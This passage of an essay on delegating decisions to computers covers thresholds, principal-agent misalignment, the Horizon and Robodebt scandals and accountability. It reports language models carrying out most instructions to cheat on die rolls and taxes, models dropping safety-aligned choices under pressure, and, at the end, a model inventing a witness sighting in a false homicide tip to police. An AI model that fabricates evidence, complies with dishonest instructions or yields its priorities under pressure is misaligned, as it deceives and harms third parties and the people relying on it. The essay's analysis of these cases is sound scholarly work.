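Once somebody has decided how bad each error is relative to the other, the rest can be calculated. Let p be the probability that a claimant is committing fraud, and let the loss be 1 for flagging an innocent person and β for missing a fraud. The expected loss is 1 − p from flagging the claimant and βp from leaving her alone, so flagging is better when p is above 1/(1 + β). If a missed fraud is 20 times as bad as a false suspicion, the office should flag anyone whose probability of fraud is above about 5%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

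*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula for donated kidneys, where a program advises whether to offer a kidney to patients in the usual order or outside it. The paper tests seven values of β. As β rises from 0.1 to 9, the probability needed to keep a kidney in the usual order falls from 91% to 10%.

Moor has a good reply, because his exception covers priorities among basic goals as well as the goals themselves. He can say that people must set β while the computer produces the scores. Officials could look at a range of thresholds, as in the kidney study, and choose one in public. Johnson's objection would then show only that people have to look for such choices before they delegate.

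People often don't check the threshold a program uses. Many programs classify a case as positive when its probability reaches 50%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention and argues that it makes sense only if the two kinds of error do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified. An office that keeps the default is weighing the two errors by programmers' habit rather than by its own values. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds that the right threshold is often uncertain in health care and criminal justice, although some common ways of evaluating programs assume a fixed one.

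The threshold is also only the most visible choice. People must also decide whether a claimant who forgot to report a week's wages committed fraud. If the program learned from past investigations, it treats every fraud that investigators missed as an honest claim. And β depends on what happens to the people the program flags, since a letter asking for a payslip is a nuisance, but someone whose payments stop for three months may lose her home.

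People can make all of these choices, so Johnson has not shown that Moor's rule is impossible to follow. But Moor was wrong that the rule would limit computers very little, because people set priorities among their basic goals every time they configure a program like this one, even if they seldom change the goals themselves.

### Delegating to an agent with different aims

Moor wanted computers to serve human ends, but people often delegate to someone whose ends differ somewhat from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational to do the same with an AI system. They call the person who may delegate the principal and the decision maker she may use the agent. Three things matter about the agent:

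- accuracy, or how close its beliefs are to the truth;
- alignment, or how closely its aims match the principal's;
- reach, or which decisions and options it has access to.

The injured worker from the earlier example is considering a retraining course and cannot tell whether it would gain her $9,000, lose her $1,000 or lose her $5,000. She thinks these outcomes are equally likely. A computer can determine which would occur. However, a college runs the computer and has set it to count each enrolment as worth an extra $2,000, so it will enrol her if the course would lose her $1,000 but not if it would lose her $5,000.

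| What the course would do (in dollars) | She decides alone | Computer with her aims | Computer with the college's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Lose 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Lose 5,000 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1,000 | 3,000 | about 2,670 |

If she decided alone, she would enrol, because the average is positive. She does much better by delegating to the college's computer, even though it sometimes acts against her interests. If its bonus were above $5,000, it would enrol her every time and she would gain nothing from its knowledge.

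Herrmann and colleagues call this context-specific delegation. The principal needs the agent to do better than she would, on average, across the decisions she is likely to face. It doesn't have to be right, or act in her interests, in every case.

Universal delegation, the willingness to hand over any decision, requires far more. If the agent shares her aims, she must have what they call total trust in it. For any quantity X and any number t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must come to expect that too. If its aims may differ from hers, then once she learns what it believes and wants, she must come to agree with its preferences. If they would still disagree about even one pair of options, she might face a decision between those two, and she would do better to make it herself. The worker could not rationally give the college's computer every decision about courses,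 because it would enrol her in one that she and the computer both knew would lose her $1,000.

The computer's reach can make the result better or worse. Suppose that it can also arrange loans that the worker could not get herself. One time in ten, this lets it enrol her in a longer course that loses her $20,000 but carries a $25,000 bonus from the college, and it does so. Her average result falls to about $400, which is worse than if she had decided alone, though the computer knows as much as before. But greater reach can also outweigh bad aims. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to harm the person it acts for would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than the best option she has on her own.

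The model supports Moor's preference for judging one kind of decision at a time, and it shows why handing over everything is different from handing over many separate things. It cannot settle his dispute with Johnson, because it assumes that the principal already knows how much she values each outcome. The benefits office has no such ranking until somebody chooses β. The model also assumes that both parties reason with perfect consistency, which the paper acknowledges is true of neither people nor current AI systems. The paper suggests that a principal could learn from experience when to delegate, but trial and error is a poor method when one mistake could do serious harm.

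### Computers with a wide range of abilities

Moor limited his argument to computers that are not persons. He explained in a note that some might be very good at particular kinds of decision, but none would have "sufficient variety of decision making abilities (among other things)" to count as a person. This was true of MYCIN and DENDRAL, but it is not a good description of a language model that can summarise medical records, write software and advise on benefit law.

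A broad range of abilities need not make a computer a person, and Moor's phrase "among other things" allows for this. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that computers can never be moral agents. It holds that to blame someone is to feel something like resentment, which can be appropriate towards a person who punches you but not towards a cat that bites you. If computers are like the cat in this respect, adding abilities will not change that. If a computer did become a person, Moor's reason for reserving basic goals would need a new defence. He took it as obvious that computers should not promote their own welfare to the detriment of humans, but a person's welfare has some claim on others, and they cannot assume that she exists to serve their ends.

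General-purpose models are a problem for Moor's reply to Johnson even if they are not persons, because they have no single threshold for people to set. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far users can shift the priorities a developer has given a model. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, including one in which contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose whether to halt production. Park asked each model 50 times, first neutrally and then with added pressure, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy.

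One comparison tested a small Meta model before and after the training developers use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The model favoured the option that fits those values in 10 of 20 dilemmas before the training and 19 after it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic favoured it in all 20. When a model initially favoured that option, pressure reversed its preference in 67% of cases for Meta's model before the training and 9% after it, compared with 25% for OpenAI's model and 2% for Anthropic's. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, the rate was 78% for OpenAI's model and 11% for Anthropic's, so an organisation that chooses a supplier may also be choosing which priorities it gets.

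This rigidity is not always a fault, since halting production at the food plant is probably right. Park's pressures also described a company's circumstances without telling the model how to rank its aims. An office that stated how many false suspicions it would accept for each fraud might have more success. Still, the models came with priorities that the people using them had not chosen. Moor could say that people at the supplier chose them, so people are in charge. But his rule doesn't specify which people, and a claimant might reasonably object if a software company's staff had decided something that her legislature should have decided.

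His question about competence is also harder to answer for a system with many uses. DENDRAL did one job, and chemists could check its work. A benefits office that installs a language model may soon use it for letters, medical summaries, fraud checks and draft rulings, after testing it on perhaps one of these. Each new use seems minor, but together they bring the office closer to universal delegation, which Herrmann and colleagues found requires almost perfect alignment.

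## The warning against uncritical trust in computers

Critics have warned since 1960 that people trust computers further than the evidence allows. A benefits office does this when it tests a language model on one task and then uses it for five. These critics do not rule out leaving any kind of decision to computers, and most of them could accept Moor's demand that a computer first demonstrate its competence. They complain that people and institutions skip the demonstration, or accept one that proves much less than they think.

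### Wiener, Samuel and machines that outrun correction

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the assumption that people can always correct a machine because they built it. He argued that people need information as well as an off switch to stop a machine. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but fall over because he cannot feel where his legs are. Similarly, people supervising a machine that works faster than they can follow may not know that they should turn it off until it has finished.

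The delay does most harm when the machine's purpose is slightly wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximize output. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that people might well use learning machines to program the launch of nuclear missiles. The machines would have to learn from war games, and if the rules rewarded the wrong things, a machine might win on points with a strategy that would destroy the country. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better give it the goal they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

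Wiener cited checkers programs that beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning as evidence that machines could surprise their makers. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known one at IBM, replied four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

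Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to. Samuel gave his program a method for adjusting its weights without knowing what those weights would be, so his slogan is true only in a sense that doesn't help anyone predict the result.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, was harsher, calling Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" that history had shown to be "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but most worked under people who had time to catch mistakes. Their record was therefore a poor test of a warning about machines that leave people no time to do so.

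### Dreyfus on skills without rules

Samuel's assurance applies to programs whose rules somebody has written down. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that much human skill has no such rules. If a programmer writes a rule to slow down when a pedestrian is about to step into the road, the program also needs rules for recognising when this is about to happen, more rules for when those apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, which make some features of a situation stand out before they start to reason.

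Dreyfus's forecast that significant progress was extremely unlikely was wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus could answer that Deep Blue searched some 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like human skill. His view is harder to defend against the example of language models, because they can handle vague requests and half-finished sentences, and nobody wrote the rules they use to do so.

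That last fact also counts in his favour. Developers made much of this progress by training programs on examples instead of writing rules by hand, which is roughly what someone who accepted his diagnosis would have advised. But training on examples makes trust harder to justify. Nobody can read how a language model produces its answers the way a physician could read MYCIN's rules, so people have to base their confidence in it on its track record.

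### Weizenbaum and Mumford on programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum thought that many large programs had reached this condition without any learning. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he described systems that teams of programmers had built over many years. Each team patched the work of the one before, and the people who knew why a given part existed had left. Nobody has a theory of such a program that would let them predict what it will do in a new case. Its owners keep it because their organisation can no longer work without it, and they still treat its output as authoritative.

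The historian Lewis Mumford had also criticised the computer, which he saw as the newest instrument of an old kind of power. He argued in *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, that rulers since the pyramid builders had organised people into what he called megamachines, in which each person does a fixed task and obeys. Mumford's explanation, written as an outsider, complements that of Weizenbaum, a programmer. People may trust a computer because they misjudge the software, but also because a powerful institution backs it and contradicting it is risky.

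However, not understanding something is a weak reason for refusing to rely on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They could observe its effects on large numbers of patients, and could stop prescribing it if they saw it harm someone. Weizenbaum's warning is therefore most serious where people can neither understand a program nor test it properly.

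### Smith on proofs of correctness

Some computer scientists hoped that mathematical proof could replace both understanding and testing. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained why it cannot, starting from a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who met to assess the signal doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not considered.

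Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, asked whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm. Programmers start from a simplified model of the world. They use this model to write a specification, which states what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which sets out the steps. A proof of correctness shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification.

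Smith gave the example of a program whose specification requires it to split a number C into two factors, A and B, such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program may now return −1 and −14. A flawless proof can show that each version meets its specification, even though neither does what the programmer wanted.

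The error at Thule was in the model, which left out the moon. A proof compares the program with the specification, and both would have left out the moon. A simulation would not have helped either, because programmers build simulations from the same model. Smith's objection applies to programs that land aircraft or administer drugs, but not to proofs in pure mathematics, which are about abstract structures.

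Programmers still face this problem. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a program that puts dashes in front of text to bring it to a chosen width. The program has a machine-checked proof, yet it adds too few dashes to some Hebrew text. In a column that egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the same point about far more dangerous software: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

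Smith thought that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as leaving the decision to a computer, because the person would also be reasoning from a partial model. Rather than conclude that people should decide instead, he suggested using treaties to slow the weapons down.

### Parnas on software that nobody could test

The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, prompted much of this writing. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft for years and had no objection to weapons research, resigned from the programme's computing panel in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the essays he submitted with his resignation.

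Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer loads a bridge with slightly more weight, it bends slightly more, so the engineer can test a limited number of loads and infer much about those in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and one changed digit can produce completely different behaviour. Programmers therefore make it reliable by using it and repairing it. He recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that people had found debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam.

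Nobody could test a missile defence system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over in less than two hours, too soon to repair anything. The enemy could change its decoys on the day and destroy some of the system's computers, so nobody could write a reliable specification. The software would also be too long to prove correct. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long, and Smith cited an estimate of at least 10 million lines for missile defence. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

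Weizenbaum argued beside Parnas in a public debate at MIT, according to Bowyer (2002). John McCarthy was again on the other side. In his draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused the critics of wishful thinking for pointing out real difficulties and too quickly concluding that nobody could overcome them. He noted that the space programme had suffered far fewer failures from software than from hardware, and he wanted someone to survey earlier large systems before drawing conclusions.

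McCarthy was right that nobody had proved the missile defence software impossible, and a survey was a sensible idea. But Parnas's most important claim was that nobody could have good reason to trust it. Engineers could correct a spacecraft's programs between flights, and each flight added evidence. A missile defence might have worked the first time, but without such evidence a president could only have guessed whether it would.

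### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was a much more ordinary system, and trust in it ruined hundreds of lives. The British Post Office began installing this accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, recorded their transactions on it. At the end of each accounting period, they counted the branch's money and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated it should have. The Post Office generally required them to make up any shortfall themselves.

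Sometimes the calculated figure was wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen froze, and each time the subpostmaster pressed the key again, Horizon silently recorded another £8,000. The branch's accounts then showed a shortfall of £24,000, though no money was missing.

The Post Office treated such figures as proof that money was missing. It brought most of the prosecutions itself, as private organisations in England are allowed to do. Many subpostmasters had signed accounts they knew didn't balance, because otherwise they could not open for the next period. Prosecutors agreed to drop theft charges against some of them if they pleaded guilty to false accounting, and sometimes also required them not to blame Horizon.

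Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from incorrect data. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

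Even if Horizon had been very reliable, the presumption would have been a poor guide. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software produces a large false shortfall only once in 10,000 balances, or about 14 times a year. If subpostmasters steal money in another 14 cases, half of the shortfalls that reach investigators are false. A court sees only the accounts in which something has gone wrong, so the software's general reliability is weak evidence that any one of them is correct.

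Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The appeal court found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

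In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Other parts of the scandal remained unsettled in 2026. In July, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions that the benefits department had brought with the Post Office's support. Convictions linked to Capture, an older Post Office system, were also in dispute. In October, Rose (2026) reported in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the compensation advisory board was concerned that legal regulators might lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

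Horizon only supplied facts, the lowest of the five degrees of delegation. People decided whom to prosecute and reached every verdict, so a rule reserving criminal convictions for human beings would have changed nothing. Uncritical trust explains the juries' verdicts better than the Post Office's conduct, because the Post Office hid faults it knew about. It was dishonest rather than credulous, and the presumption that computers work correctly made its dishonesty much easier.

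### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. The computer calculated correctly, but the rule it applied was wrong. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and then correctly reports no income while he claims benefits. Averaged over the year, his income is $1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight of his claim. Officials had earlier used such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, people in his position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

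The Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated by income averaging was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Testing whether the program followed its specification would not have found the fault, because someone had to ask whether the specification was lawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began.

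### What distrust costs

Refusing to trust a computer can also kill people. On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. A collision-avoidance computer signaled the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, who did not know this, told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The cargo plane was also descending, on its own computer's instructions, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The Russian crew's manuals had not been clear about which instruction took priority. International rules now direct pilots to follow the computer.

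Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, saw refusing to delegate as a failing in its own right, and wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". There is evidence that people resist delegating for bad reasons. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports experiments in which people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They forgave similar or larger mistakes in people.

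People do not generally distrust computers, however. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In experiments on automation bias, people accepted computer output with too little checking. Together, these results suggest that people trust computers too much until they notice an error, and may then trust them too little, instead of basing their trust on the computer's actual record.

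The obvious remedy is to test the computer and rely on it only as far as the results justify, and the critics could mostly agree with this. Smith wrote that programs usually earn acceptance by proving reliable in the situations they were built for, and that a proof is at best added insurance. Collision-avoidance computers have a narrow task, and engineers can check them against huge numbers of flights. Testing helps less when the conditions of use cannot be reproduced, as in missile defence. It also fails when the owners of the results hide them, as the Post Office did, so somebody independent needs access to the error records.

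### Chatbots and the 2026 midterm elections

The warning now also applies to ordinary people, because they consult language models directly. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. About 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

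Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test that a nonprofit commissioned before the November midterm elections. Researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools questions from popular Google searches, word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

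Error rates differed widely between chatbots. On voting questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's story, Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar.

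The Washington Post found further errors when it asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot. The chatbots often relied on websites that were wrong and seemed to have been produced with AI's help. A voter who checked an answer by searching the web might therefore find the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

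Neither test compared chatbots with what people learn from friends, campaign leaflets or an ordinary search, so the tests do not show that voters would do better without chatbots. They do show that a good general impression of a chatbot is weak evidence that its answers about voting are correct. Someone who has had a year of excellent help from Claude with spreadsheets has learned almost nothing about its accuracy on registration deadlines, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one. Voters can confirm the date with the local election office in a few minutes, but if they miss the deadline, they may have to wait until the next election.

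## The view that whoever decides must be able to answer for it

Some people think a computer should never have the final say over anything that seriously affects others, however accurate it is. They argue that when a decision harms someone, somebody must be able to explain it, take the blame and make amends, and that a computer can do none of these things. They draw this conclusion from cases like that of a voter who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date. If she complains to the chatbot, it will probably apologise, but the apology is worth very little because the chatbot loses nothing by it and cannot get her vote back.

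The argument also requires that whoever answers for a decision be the one who made it, though people rarely state this premise. Otherwise a computer could decide and somebody else could answer. People often arrange things this way among themselves. Employers pay for their staff's mistakes, and parents apologise when a child breaks a window. The argument therefore depends mostly on this premise, and its defenders have to explain why the premise should hold for computers when it doesn't hold for employees. They might say that an employee can also answer for himself, and that the prospect of having to do so makes him careful.

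### The line attributed to IBM

The best-known version of the argument is a page, supposedly from IBM training in 1979, which states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traced it to a photograph that a Twitter user posted in February 2017. The page had reportedly turned up among the work papers of the user's father, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found no copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now repeats the line in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further source.

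The evidence for the line's origin is one photograph and one person's account. People who enlarged the photograph could read other text showing through the paper, including a statement that a computer has "whatever authority is granted it by the social environment". An elaborate hoax seems unlikely, but nothing suggests that the line was ever IBM policy. The line leaves out the premise that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it.

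### What "responsible" can mean

In *Computers in control*, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999) distinguished six senses of "responsible" and asked in which of them a computer could be responsible for a decision. An icy road can be responsible for a crash because it caused the crash, and a thermostat is responsible for a room's temperature because controlling it is the thermostat's job. A computer that refuses the injured worker's disability claim can be responsible in both ways. But when people call an official responsible, they may also mean that the official owes the worker an explanation, deserves blame or must compensate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists Kuflik among the critics who deny that computers have the capacities that make people moral agents.

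Kuflik accepted that it can be reasonable to defer to a computer's expertise, except in tasks such as choosing a friend's gift, which he thought people should do themselves. In his view, though, people cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check from time to time that the computer is working as they authorised it to, and be ready to withdraw its authority.

This allows much more than the IBM line does. A benefits office could let a computer make final rulings if its staff audited a sample every month and could shut the system down. But if the computer wrongly refuses the injured worker's claim in March and the office withdraws the computer's authority in December, the audit hasn't helped her unless someone can also reopen her case.

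Kuflik also argued that people can gain only limited reliability from devices they design, because the designers, whatever materials they use, are finite and fallible. Fallible people can still build something more reliable than themselves. If two inspectors each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred. But if both learned from the same flawed manual, the second inspector adds very little, just as having more than one designer did not help at Thule, where they all forgot to account for the moon.

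Kuflik added that people magnify their own fallibility when they rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience behind the programs. This is a good reason to keep some people who can notice mistakes that the designers shared. It doesn't limit how well a computer can perform, as the early checkers programs showed.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Even when somebody ought to answer for what a computer did, that person may be hard to find. In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability: many people sharing the work, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it.

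The usual example of the problem of many hands is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Each failure might have been harmless without the others. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

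The injured worker could run into the other barriers at the benefits office. The supplier tells her that all large programs have bugs, as though no one could be blamed for the one that affected her claim. Her caseworker says that the computer refused the claim, which is true but doesn't tell her who chose its rules. Under the licence, the supplier keeps all rights in the program and accepts no liability for its errors.

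None of these excuses is very good. A hospital that cannot prevent every infection still has to answer for surgeons who don't wash their hands. But most of these excuses are available even when a person makes the final decision, as in the Horizon cases. Reserving the final decision for people would therefore leave most of Nissenbaum's barriers in place.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the stronger claim that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. If an ordinary machine works as its operating manual describes, the operator answers for what happens, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does.

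This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold, because no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias imagined a robot pet that tries different ways of walking and discovers that galloping saves its battery. It gallops through the flat and injures a child. The parents didn't tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer didn't program it to. The manufacturer can't eliminate such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

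But people can be responsible for an accident without having predicted exactly how it would happen. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite. In a footnote, Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. Responsibility doesn't require that guarantee. A company that knows one in a thousand of its brakes will fail can't say which car will crash, but it is certainly responsible for selling them. In another footnote, Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

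The remaining gap is narrower. It covers kinds of harm that even a careful maker could not have foreseen, and perhaps harms from a risk that people knowingly accepted. Matthias's example of an accepted risk was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant it would frighten some healthy people. Such a program can make a mistake without anyone having done anything wrong, and society already shares the cost of some blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

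### Blaming computers and cheating through them

Delegation might also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imaginary errors, one in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a computer rejected a qualified job applicant. The interviewers varied whether the computer acted alone, with a low-ranking operator or under an expert's supervision.

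The students in Friedman and Millett's study knew how computers work, but 79% judged that computers can make decisions, 45% that they can have intentions, and 83% that they can do at least one of these. About 21%, or six students, consistently blamed the computer for the errors. Yet they did not seem to blame it as they would a person. In 96% of their justifications for blaming the computer, they pointed to its part in the events that led to the harm, as someone might blame an icy road for a crash. When students blamed people, 80% of their justifications concerned a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. The sample is tiny, and Friedman and Millett did not report whether the students who blamed the computer blamed people less.

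In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when a machine can cheat for them. In their first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

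| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

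In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. The dial may make the effect look larger than it is, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

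Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without stating it explicitly, because they can then avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured cheating, not feelings of responsibility. The researchers did ask participants about their moral emotions, but could not clearly interpret the answers.

Their later experiments are the best support for the unstated premise. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and language models, first for reporting die rolls and then for reporting taxable income. The human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A human subordinate can therefore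 stop some wrongdoing before anyone has to answer for it. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they cheated much less when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. Park's dilemmas about the food plant also suggest that developers can train some models to resist pressure.

### Who else could answer

A legislature can decide in advance who will pay for a computer's mistakes. It could make the owner of a delivery robot liable for any injury the robot causes, even if the owner was careful. The victim would get compensation, but not necessarily an explanation, and the blame might fall on whoever was easiest to identify. Bonderud describes a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising, admitted looking at a phone, and police arrested the driver on a charge of vehicular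 homicide. The duty to supervise made it clear whom to arrest, but not how much blame the company deserved for software that failed to detect the motorcyclist.

Keeping a human decision maker doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the decision either. Long before computers, large organisations involved so many people in a decision that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible, and the lawyers behind the Post Office prosecutions may yet escape blame. That is no reason to give up on accountability, though.

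Another possibility is to hold the computer itself accountable. A comment on Masley's blog argues that we hold people accountable only to change bad behaviour, and that training does this to AI. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders similarly proposed treating some computer systems as accountable but not responsible, like a dog that its owner corrects. But retraining the benefits computer would help only later claimants, and the injured worker would still want an explanation and her money. Deborah Johnson objected to Floridi and Sanders that calling computers moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

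That leaves the people who chose to delegate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on public offices where computers largely decide student loans, benefits and tax returns. Responsibility there has moved from the officials whom citizens meet to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into programs. If they hold the power, it seems fair that they should answer for what the computer decides. Two events in 2026 tested whether they do so in practice.

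### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report. Anthropic's instructions to the model included never logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

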